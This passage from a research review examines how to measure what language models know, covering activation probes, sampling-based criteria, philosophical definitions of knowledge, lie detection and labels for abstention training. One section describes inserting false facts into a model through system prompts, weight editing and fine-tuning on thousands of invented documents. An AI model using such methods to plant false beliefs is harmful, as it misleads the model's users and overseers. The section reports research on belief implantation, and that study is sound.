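The probe was also trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. So some of the original gap may reflect the probe's extra training rather than better information in the activations.

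Averaging the two signals helped in four of the six cases, so each contains information the other lacks, but the gains were modest. On SciQ they were 0.9 and 1.9 points, compared with the probe's leads over the model of 2.7 and 4.5 points, although Liu and colleagues call the gains nearly as large as the leads.

Later work also finds extra information in the activations, but sometimes very little. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available output-side signals into one strong baseline, then added activations. This raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. A probe can score well by itself and still add this little, because the outputs may already contain most of the information it detects.

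Other results suggest a larger mismatch. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some types of error, including questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Part of the gain on those questions comes from how the researchers selected them, since the same wrong answer had to make up at least half of the samples, so a majority vote almost always failed. Question difficulty can't explain the rest, for the same reason as in *Inside-Out*. *Inside-Out* later measured this kind of mismatch more carefully and found a 40% gap.

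### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A simple check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and see whether its accuracy falls to chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for models that answer from retrieved documents, using probes that sort the evidence available to a model into three classes. Across 13 models, accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.332, about what guessing would give.

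Passing this check is weak evidence that a probe measures knowledge. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including the topic and wording of the questions, so a probe that had learned only to recognize rare subjects would also fall to chance. The check can expose a technical mistake, such as test examples that also appear in the training data, but it can't distinguish knowledge from a surface feature.

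A control task is a more demanding test because a probe can do well on it by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang proposed the idea in 2019, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates it with a probe that is supposed to detect grammatical roles but might just memorize that "walk" is a verb. In the control task, researchers assign each word a random part of speech and keep it the same wherever the word appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 0.95 on the real task and 0.90 on the control, its selectivity is only 0.05, and memorizing could explain most of its success.

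A control for a probe that predicts success should preserve the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed states, using activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning. The suspected shortcut was position. Suppose equal numbers of states come from an early and a late position, and 10% of the early states and 90% of the late states succeed. A probe that detects only position would then have an AUROC of 0.90.

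The researchers therefore shuffled the labels within each position, which keeps these success rates but randomizes which questions succeed. A probe that reads only the position does equally well on the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is 0. The actual probes' selectivity, measured in AUROC, averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and was positive for all 50. For a question-only probe, the equivalent test would shuffle the correctness labels within each topic. That would not rule out finer clues, such as how famous a person is compared with others in the same field.

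### A baseline that reads only the text

Another way to test for surface features is to predict the model's success without its activations, as Ghosh and colleagues did with word counts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* uses a text model with only 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. It predicted from the question alone whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.826 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions. A probe on LLaMA's activations reached 0.888. When the test questions came from topics absent from the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.576 for the text model and 0.703 for the probe.

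Some of the text model's success comes from faulty labels. If a dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader marks other correct answers as wrong. A probe can then improve its score by learning which topics often have such errors, which is information about the dataset rather than the model.

The study subtracts the text model's AUROC from the probe's and treats the difference as the model's self-awareness. The difference is 0.06 on the original data and 0.13 on new topics, and the researchers conclude that information about the model plays a larger part when the question contains few clues. But the largest possible difference was 0.17 on the original data and 0.42 on new topics. The probe achieved about 35% and 30% of those maximums, so its contribution hardly changed. The subtraction also attributes to the question any information that the text and the activations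 share.

*FactCheckmate* (2024) argues instead that activations explain its probe's success and that question difficulty plays no part. The probe predicted errors with more than 70% accuracy before the model answered. This alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the small text model reached 73% on ParaRel without any activations.

### New datasets and new wordings

A probe that detects correctness in general should also work on datasets it wasn't trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, maths and film reviews, and tested them on the others. Within a dataset, the probes worked well, especially when they used the activations at the words that give the answer. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.85 at those words and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

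On other datasets, most AUROCs were above 0.5, but they rarely beat a simple score taken from the model's outputs at the answer tokens. An AUROC above 0.5 was also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers replaced every AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value. No result could therefore be below 0.5, and a probe that ranked the answers in reverse counted as a success.

Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truth in several skill-specific ways. Each probe may instead have learned features of its own dataset, and a failure to transfer is consistent with either explanation. On ParaRel, switching to new topics lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.888 to 0.703, even though the skill stayed the same. On those topics, a score based on the model's first-token probabilities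 did slightly better than the probe, at 0.731, when the prompt asked for a one-word answer.

Rewording a question can have an even larger effect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found an "honesty direction" with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording. Replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating the questions into another language and back lowered the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. With 106 questions per version, the lowest values are within sampling error of chance. These models had been fine-tuned on incorrect responses, so the direction may have little to do with how an ordinary model represents what it knows.

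Such a drop could come from the probe or from the activations. To find out which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the altered text. They tested ten models from four families, altering statements by adding typos, changing the word order and translating them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated simple, unaltered true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the model assigned the text a lower probability, even though the probes had trained on text with the same kind of alteration. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to its training data.

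P(True) also declined on the altered statements, more steeply than the probes did. The model may have failed to recognize some facts in an unfamiliar form, in which case the lower AUROC correctly reflects what it could still recall. Typos and unusual word order also make text harder to read, so they are a harder test than natural paraphrase.

When Haller and colleagues trained a non-linear probe on negated statements, however, it worked about as well as on the originals, so the activations still contained the information. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had found that existing probes failed to generalize in very basic ways, including to negated statements. Those probes had therefore learned something narrower than truth. For example, a probe that detects only a link between "Paris" and "capital of France" would accept both "Paris is the capital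 of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France".

### Does the model use what a probe can decode?

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a probe's performance need not correlate with how important the information is for the task.

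Researchers can also add a probe's direction to the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. In every model tested, steering towards the opposite answer flipped the final answer more often than steering in a perpendicular direction, although the perpendicular direction also flipped a noticeable share of answers. This is good evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects, but that information is about which answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. The experiments that steered stated confidence have a similar limit, because they changed how the model rated an answer but not which answer it chose.

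*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that steering along a truth direction did not make a model answer truthfully. After training with rewards, the model never answered a "rival" truthfully, although a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly from its activations. The researchers added the truth direction at four strengths and tested 1,000 cases at each. None produced a truthful answer, so the success rate at each strength is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But the largest change was only 8.6% of the typical size of the activations, so stronger steering might still have an effect. The rate of truthful answers was also zero before steering, so the test could detect only an increase.

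A failed intervention is hard to interpret unless the same method works somewhere else. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked for this by steering the model towards a different candidate at the point where it states its answer. This changed none of 400 answers, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion. They then swapped whole activation states between runs. The swap often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but it changed the eventual answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. They treat this result as exploratory because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

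*FactCheckmate* uses a second small model to alter the activations when its probe predicts an error, and reports that the output was on average 34.4% more factual than the original model's. However, the second model learned its alterations from training data, so it may have supplied information that the original model lacked. Interventions can also make correct answers wrong, so *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts the problems that steering makes worse as well as those it improves.

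### Detecting an error without knowing the answer

A probe can recognize a wrong answer even if the model has no information about the right one. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". If the model has stored nothing about Brenda Johnston, its activations may indicate that it had nothing relevant to recall. A probe can learn to detect this and give "Portland" a low score. It would probably give "Seattle" and "Boston" low scores too, and the model would still not know the city.

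Detecting an error is enough to identify the right answer when a question has only two possible answers. If the question is whether Sting is a police officer, rejecting "yes" leaves only "no", whereas rejecting one birthplace leaves thousands of others. All the questions in Liu and colleagues' experiments had two options.

The study with the Portland example separates errors that lack stored information from errors that rely on it. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If they changed by more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" illustrates this type, because the model has a strong link between Obama and Chicago but applies it to the wrong question. The researchers then measured how well three signals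 separated each type of error from correct answers:

| Signal | Unassociated errors, LLaMA-3-8B | Associated errors, LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated errors, Mistral-7B | Associated errors, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

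The number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page predicted LLaMA's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, without access to the model. Much of the probe's 0.93 could therefore come from recognizing familiar subjects. Associated errors were much harder to detect, which fits the paper's conclusion that activations mainly reflect recall.

The evidence supports "mainly", but it doesn't show that information about truth is completely absent. The probe's AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63 are above chance, while probability and popularity were useless on the same errors. Part of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers also comes from how the researchers sorted the errors, because they counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject more strongly than the average correct answer did. They partly address this by separately intervening on the activations themselves,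 where associated errors again resembled correct answers.

A probe's overall score depends on the mix of errors. About 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated, which makes errors look easy to detect. For the most popular subjects, the share was about 71%, so a probe may be less reliable on the topics people ask about most.

*Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) concludes that models are aware of hallucination, because a model's activations differ when the same question is paired with a correct answer and with a hallucinated one. This design is stronger than comparing different questions, but the two answers can still differ in probability or in how naturally they are worded. The best evidence that a model knows an answer it doesn't give comes from probes that pick the right answer out of many, as in the experiments of Orgad and colleagues and of Gekhman and colleagues. A probe's low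 score for one wrong answer is much weaker evidence.

Probes with only two classes make this distinction hard to see because they must classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has stored nothing about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a probe with a third class for statements that are neither.

### Probes and beliefs

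Levinstein and Herrmann question whether probes could identify a model's beliefs even if they generalized well. They examined two methods on LLaMA 30b. Azaria and Mitchell's method trains a small neural network on statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues' method uses no such labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that, for conceptual reasons, neither method is likely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

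Truth is correlated with other properties. "Paris is the capital of France" is both true and widely repeated, so a probe trained on such statements could learn either property. Common misconceptions can separate the two, because a claim such as "people use only 10% of their brains" is widely repeated but false. Separating "true" from "accepted by the people who wrote the labels" is harder, because the two differ only where the labels are wrong. Training without labels, as Burns and colleagues do, does not solve the problem. Their method looks for a property that reverses when a statement is negated. What a well-informed person would accept also reverses, so the method could find that property instead of the model's own view.

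A model trained on human text is likely to represent what various people would say, because this helps it predict what they write. A probe could therefore find an accurate representation of expert opinion in a model that does not treat that opinion as its own. Causal tests can help by showing whether the representation affects the model's answers across different prompts and tasks, but they can't settle the question alone, because a model imitating an expert would also use its representation of what the expert thinks.

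None of this implies that models have no beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the same work, Levinstein and Herrmann reject several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs because, they say, these rest on a philosophical mistake. They object to the probes, which can score accurately without measuring what the model believes.

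## By what standard could one criterion be preferred?

To say that one criterion is better than another at finding what a model knows, a researcher needs some view of what knowing is. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. Most of them build on belief. On this account, a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. For example, it believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany if it strongly prefers "Berlin" to "Hamburg" and other cities. The definitions are:

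- **True belief:** the claim is true, and the model believes it, along with everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Justified true belief:** the claim is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification, such as correct reasoning or a training document that states the claim.
- **Virtue:** the claim is true, and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at the truth.
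- **Successful prediction:** the model probably believes the claim and its relevant consequences, and these are true.
- **Knowledge as basic:** knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus other conditions. For a model, Fierro and colleagues translate this as having the claim in a "knowledge bank". The translation is loose, because a view about which concept is basic implies nothing about where a system keeps its facts.

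The definitions can disagree about whether a model knows a given fact. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not meet the true-belief definition. It meets the justification definition because it gave a correct explanation when asked to reason step by step, and it meets the prediction definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right in most cases.

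The contradiction depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a rule without exceptions. A zoologist might say that sentence and mean only that most mammals don't. The true-belief definition is also very strict, since it requires believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, which nobody does.

The same researchers surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular overall, with agreement from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. For justified true belief, the figures were 47% and 57%. Both definitions exclude lucky guesses, but none of the criteria compared so far directly checks how a model arrived at its answer. Each criterion covers only part of a definition:

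| Criterion | Closest definition | What the criterion does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy correctness | True belief | Confidence, and consistency with other beliefs |
| Sampling accuracy | True belief | Consistency with other beliefs |
| Sampling agreement | Belief only | Truth |
| Verbalized confidence and P(True) | Belief, or part of a justification | Truth, and the grounds for the confidence |
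| P(IK) head and question-only probe | True belief, estimated from other questions | Which answer the model believes |
| Answer-level probe | An entry in a knowledge bank | Whether the model uses the entry |

Philosophy therefore doesn't establish which criterion is best. But it does show that defining knowledge as agreement among sampled answers leaves out truth, which every belief-based definition of knowledge requires.

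### A tendency to answer or a stored fact

Most of the criteria treat knowledge as a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a model can be disposed to answer "Canberra" even if nobody asks. An answer-level probe instead tests for a representation, something inside the model that stands for the fact.

Whether a model shows a disposition depends on the test conditions. Greedy correctness tests one prompt with one way of decoding, while sampling accuracy tests one prompt with many random draws. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses wider conditions and counts a model as knowing a fact only if it can answer every test question about it. Some of those questions reverse the fact, so this criterion is closer than the others to the prediction definition, which also covers consequences.

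The paper uses behaviour even to measure what a model has stored, partly because it treats the reliability of methods that read internal states as an open question. Outputs can be evidence that a model has stored a fact, and activations can help predict what it will answer. The distinction between a disposition and a representation is therefore different from the distinction between outputs and activations.

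*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that some philosophical accounts of belief require no internal representation. For researchers who look for one, the paper proposes four standards: the representation should be accurate, be coherent, and work the same way across topics, and the model should use it. Accuracy and coherence are not enough, because many structures in a model could roughly satisfy the coherence conditions that current probes test. Use is the standard that connects a representation to a disposition, and testing for it requires causal experiments as well as decoding.

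Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method, which avoids choosing between the two views. This describes the disagreement precisely, but someone who has to give the question one label still needs a reason to prefer one score.

### When a criterion corrects the labels it learned from

Researchers train heads and probes on graded answers, and then sometimes use them to argue that graded answers miss part of what a model knows. This argument can be circular. Suppose greedy correctness mislabels 50 of 1,000 questions because of lucky guesses and slips. If researchers use those labels to score measures of knowledge, a perfect measure would score 95%, while a probe that copied the labels, mistakes included, would score 100%.

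A P(IK) head is trained to predict sampling accuracy, so its output can't be used to overrule that accuracy. A difference between the two isn't evidence of hidden knowledge.

Training a probe on graded answers is fairly harmless if the training questions are clear cases and the test questions are disputed ones. A researcher could train the probe on questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong across several prompts, then apply it to questions where the criteria disagree. Nearly everyone would accept the training labels, whichever criterion they prefer, and none of those labels would be for disputed questions.

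*Inside-Out* partly follows this plan. Gekhman and colleagues test the probe only on facts it was not trained on, and they take the correct answers from a database. They can therefore check whether the probe ranked the right answer first without using greedy correctness as the standard, but the database can't establish whether a good ranking amounts to knowledge.

But clear cases may differ from disputed ones in more than clarity. Suppose every clearly known question is about a famous person and every clearly unknown one is about an obscure person. A probe that detects only fame would classify all of them correctly. It would also label a disputed question about a famous person as known, even if the model had stored the wrong answer. To rule this out, the researcher needs evidence about the disputed questions that doesn't come from the probe's training labels.

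### Tests that do not assume a winner

Stability is one such test. If a criterion is supposed to measure knowledge of a fact, its label should not change when someone rewords the question. Fierro and colleagues note that the usual fill-in-the-blank tests count a fact as known if a single wording produces the right answer, even though the same model may give a different answer, such as "Hamburg", to another wording. However, a criterion that labels every question as known is perfectly stable but uninformative, and an unstable label can be accurate if the model's ability depends on the wording. Stability is therefore most useful for comparing criteria that have similar acceptance rates and predict success about equally well.

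One criterion could be preferred if its labels better predict the model's success in new settings, where success is harder to achieve by accident. A researcher measures each criterion under one prompt, then checks which labels best predict correct answers under a different prompt, with time to reason, or after further training. The test should concentrate on disputed questions, since the criteria give the same labels on the others. In a small example from the PaLM 2-S experiments, a rare correct sample predicted some success on questions that greedy correctness would label as unknown, once the model was fine-tuned.

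This test is biased toward criteria based on greedy answers if success in the new setting means a correct greedy answer. Measuring success in several ways, such as with free answers, multiple choice and tasks that depend on the fact, reduces that bias.

Agreement between two measures on a disputed fact is also informative if they were built independently and use different evidence, like an answer-level probe and a test that places a relevant passage before the question. It is less informative when sampling agreement and P(True) match, because one strong association, such as the one between Australia and Sydney, can raise both.

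The independent measure also has to be about what the model knows. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, tested an entropy score on three sets of questions that people had written to be answerable or unanswerable. Averaged across the two kinds of question, entropy's success rate was 67–70% on each set, compared with 61–63% for the best of the other methods. But a particular model may be unable to answer an answerable question, such as one asking for the name of an obscure author's spouse. The result is evidence that entropy helps to detect questions without answers, and much weaker evidence that it measures what a model knows.

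### Facts that researchers inserted

The most direct test is to change what a model has learned and see which criteria respond. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually one at a time. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers used three methods:

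- They put the fact in a system prompt, choosing the most convincing of 20 versions.
- They edited selected weights with AlphaEdit, a method that replaces one association with another.
- They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether it would stick to the fact under pressure, they told the model that it had learned something false, asked it to find mistakes in a text that contained the fact, and had another language model argue against the fact for four turns.

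Prompted and document-trained models both used most of the facts in related tasks. Under pressure, the prompted models often stopped asserting the facts, while the document-trained models mostly kept asserting them, except for some of the most obviously false ones. Weight editing worked poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on 200 statements of general knowledge, then checked whether it classified the false version of each inserted fact as true and the correct version as false. It usually did, for both prompted and document-trained models. The main exceptions were again the most obviously false facts.

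The result for prompted models matters most for choosing a criterion. A system prompt doesn't change any weights, so a measure of stored facts should have given the same result as before, but the probe responded to what the prompt presented as true. P(IK) also rose when Kadavath and colleagues placed a relevant article before a question. An answer-level probe therefore doesn't necessarily measure what a model has stored, even though it reads activations. The challenges were better at separating facts in the prompt from facts in the weights. However, a model that gives way to an argument may still have accepted the claim at first, since people also sometimes believe what they have just read and drop it when someone objects.

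A stricter probe gave a different result for the document-trained models. The researchers inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not inserted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe classified most of the inserted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were the most plausible ones: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events that could easily have happened.

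The probe may have picked up traces of the training documents rather than hidden disbelief in the other facts. Those documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text does. The inserted true facts partly control for this, because the probe had to classify them as true although they also came from invented documents. The later events are also a weak test, since the original model already treated many of the false versions as plausible.

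Researchers can know exactly what they trained a model on and still not know what it learned, because behavioural tests can disagree. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Invented facts about invented people would allow a cleaner comparison of the criteria, because the model can't have learned them beforehand. Suppose that by one criterion the model knows 40% of such facts before insertion and 90% afterwards, while by another it knows 5% before and 70% afterwards. More of the inserted facts count as known under the first criterion, but the increase is larger under the second, at 65 points instead of 50. Slocum and colleagues did not compare stated confidence, P(True) and question-only probes in this way, so we can't use their results to rank all the criteria in this literature.

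Removing facts is a less certain test than inserting invented ones, because a researcher can be sure that an invented fact is absent before inserting it but has to check whether a removal worked. A better design would compare the treated model with an otherwise identical one that never saw the fact.

Experiments that edit facts in a model can also mix definitions of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues point out that researchers often select facts the model "knows" because it answered correctly once, but judge the edit by whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is reworded. A fact can therefore count as known before the edit even if it would fail the test used afterwards.

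### One disputed question in three uses

The best criterion may depend on what the label is for. In the earlier "Boston" example, the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and greedy decoding ends with one of three wrong cities. Suppose an answer-level probe also ranks "Boston" above every other candidate.

If the purpose is to decide whether to answer, what matters is whether the answer that the user will receive is right. Take the scoring rule from the Qwen experiments, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The expected scores are:

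| Way of answering | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | −2 |
| One random sample | 0.30 | −1.1 |
| The probe's favourite among ten samples | 0.97 | about 0.9 |

The model should decline in the first two cases and answer in the third, although its weights are the same in all three. A label for this purpose has to refer to the whole system that produces the answer.

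In the last row, a grader with the gold answer can see that the probe's first choice, "Boston", is correct, but a system deciding whether to answer can't. In the *Inside-Out* experiments, the probe chose a correct answer for only about half of the questions whose samples contained one. If the chance of being right were also 50% here, the expected score would be −0.5, and declining would still be better. To justify answering, the probe's score would have to show when its first choice is likely to be right.

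Honesty depends on whether a model's assertions match its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. A model that is settled on the wrong answer "Sydney" and gives that answer is mistaken but not dishonest. Greedy correctness and sampling accuracy measure whether answers are correct, so they are the wrong measures for judging honesty.

The probe's ranking doesn't make the model's wrong answer to the "Boston" question a lie. The model gives "Boston" in only 30% of its samples, so it has no settled answer to conceal. It would be more reasonable to object if the model gave a wrong city and claimed to be 95% sure, because it gives that city in only about 15% of its samples and the claim would overstate how settled the answer is. Evidence of a lie would need to show at least that the model stably represents "Boston" as the answer, uses that representation elsewhere, and still asserts something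 else. A truth probe alone isn't enough, because it can classify a claim as true that the model soon gives up, as with the prompted models of Slocum and colleagues.

In research on "honesty alignment", honesty often means something else. Ni and colleagues, for instance, want a model's confidence to be calibrated to accuracy, so that it equals the share of the model's possible answers that are correct. A model that sincerely expressed full confidence in "Sydney" would fail by this standard, although its statement would match its tendency to give that answer.

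Checking that information has been removed from a model requires the most lenient criterion for knowledge, because removal fails if there is any way to recover the information. The "Boston" question fails this test because ten samples will include the answer 97% of the time, even though greedy decoding never reveals it.

The harder case is an answer that a probe ranks first but that never appears in 1,000 samples. Its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 disclosures in a million queries. Gekhman and colleagues give the unexpected release of sensitive information as a reason to study hidden knowledge. Other prompts might also bring the answer out, so the encoding rule in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which requires only one success, is better for assessing this risk than the paper's rule for knowing.

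A lenient test produces more false positives, for example when a probe is biased toward tidy names or a model guesses correctly. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by running the same tests on a model that never saw the information. If one method recovers the information more often than lucky guesses would, that shows the information remains, but however many methods fail, another might still succeed.

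### Labels for abstention training

A fourth use is to decide which questions a model should learn to decline. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes the recipe that most methods for this follow. Researchers divide the training questions into answerable and unanswerable, pair the first group with answers and the second with refusals, and fine-tune the model on these pairs. The methods differ mainly in how they divide the questions.

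Zhang and colleagues used correctness in one version of R-Tuning and entropy in another. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) instead sampled ten answers and by default counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. The paper points out that a higher threshold makes the model more conservative and a lower one makes it more aggressive. Under the default rule, the training set will contain many refusals for questions that the model usually gets right.

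For the "Boston" question, greedy correctness and the rule of ten correct answers both lead to "I don't know". A criterion based on the probe would lead to "Boston". A criterion based on entropy can lead to a third result, because the label only determines whether the model should answer, and some methods use the model's own answer as the training target. If the entropy falls below the threshold, the model would learn to repeat the wrong city.

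*Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle class between the two labels, for correct answers with low probability and other uncertain cases. Its score is p for a correct answer with probability p, and 1 − p for a wrong one. This works as intended for probabilities above 0.5. But an answer with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.3 if it is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, so the wrong answer counts as showing more knowledge. A middle class is sensible for a question like the "Boston" one, but this formula can rank such questions in the wrong order.

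Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) make the closest comparison of labels in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from each of several datasets, using the same procedure each time. They chose which questions the model should refuse based on correctness, the entropy of the exact strings, or semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. For the other questions, they trained the model on its own original answers.

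They judged the results with a measure they call the accuracy-engagement distance. If a model answers a share c of all questions correctly and a share i incorrectly, and declines the rest, then

distance = √((i² + (1 − c)²) / 2).

A model that answers everything correctly scores 0, and one that answers everything incorrectly scores 1. A model that always declines scores 0.71. These are the average distances on questions from the same datasets as the training questions:

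| Labels set by | Short answers | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.467 | 0.380 |
| Correctness | 0.469 | 0.399 |
| Entropy of exact strings | 0.438 | 0.521 |
| Semantic entropy, with a large model comparing meanings | 0.428 | 0.364 |

Labels based on semantic entropy gave the best average result in both columns, while labels based on correctness did no better than the original model. Semantic entropy also did best on datasets outside the training data, with distances (lower is better) of 0.473 for short answers and 0.406 for sentences, compared with 0.508 and 0.438 for correctness. Tjandra and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy is a clearer training signal than correctness. That would be surprising, because it would mean that training on a criterion that ignores the gold answers helps a model avoid errors more than training on one that uses them.

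The experiment doesn't establish this, because it changed more than the labels. For each entropy criterion, the researchers trained models at nine thresholds and kept the one with the lowest distance on 500 graded validation questions. Correctness had no threshold, so its share of refusals was fixed at the model's error rate, while the share for each entropy criterion could be selected from nine options. The procedure as tested therefore also needed gold answers, although computing the entropy did not.

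Exact-string entropy probably did poorly on full sentences because the highest threshold, 2.25, was too low. Ten differently worded sentences have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if they all mean the same thing. If the researchers used natural logarithms, any question with ten different wordings therefore counted as unknown at every threshold. The paper's largest improvement, 30.1%, is for semantic entropy over this criterion. Semantic entropy's improvement over the correctness criterion on full sentences was about 9%.

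The distance also has a preference built into it. Declining a question that the model gets right with probability s lowers the distance only if

s < i / (i + 1 − c).

For a model that answers everything, the limit is 0.5. If it has declined enough questions to bring i to 0.2 and c to 0.4, the limit falls to 0.25. A question with a 30% chance of success is therefore worth declining at first but worth answering later. A different measure could favour a different label, so the table's ranking applies to this purpose and this trade-off.

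Much of the other evidence compares models trained to abstain with models that were not. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that their refusal-trained models declined an extremely high share of questions that have no answer, while the original models and those given ordinary fine-tuning had low refusal rates. This is evidence that the training works, but not that one way of choosing the labels is better than another.

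The 2025 study by Ni and colleagues comes closer to isolating the labels, although it trained a confidence score and not a decision to abstain. One version learned to predict sampling agreement and another learned to predict sampling accuracy. Both used the same model, the same kind of head and more than 560,000 questions, so the main difference was the target. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the greedy answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was correct:

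| Test questions | Sampling agreement itself | Head trained on agreement | Head trained on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.890 |
| Natural Questions | 0.807 | 0.779 | 0.849 |
| HotpotQA | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.856 |
| ParaRel | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.881 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.554 | 0.544 | 0.840 |

The choice of label made little difference on TriviaQA but a very large difference on ParaRel and 2WikiMultihopQA, where agreement predicted correctness poorly. The model probably repeated many wrong answers to questions in those two datasets.

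A small number of graded answers recovered most of the lost performance. After training on agreement for all the questions and then on accuracy for only 1,000, the head reached 0.821 on 2WikiMultihopQA and averaged 0.844 across the five datasets. Training only on the same 1,000 graded questions gave an average of 0.734. The head therefore learned something useful from the agreement labels, even though they were misleading as a final target.

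The test measures correctness, so it favours a head trained on accuracy. Performance in a new setting is a fairer comparison. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the training data, the head trained first on agreement and then on accuracy outperformed the one trained only on accuracy, even when both had all 560,000 graded questions. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the use of the model's own signals instead of task-specific labels.

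None of these studies varies only which questions are labeled for refusal in abstention training. Such an experiment would use the same model, questions and target answers for every criterion, and each criterion would select the same share of questions for refusal. Without these controls, when a model declines more sensibly, the cause may be a better criterion, a better threshold or the answers it learned for the remaining questions.
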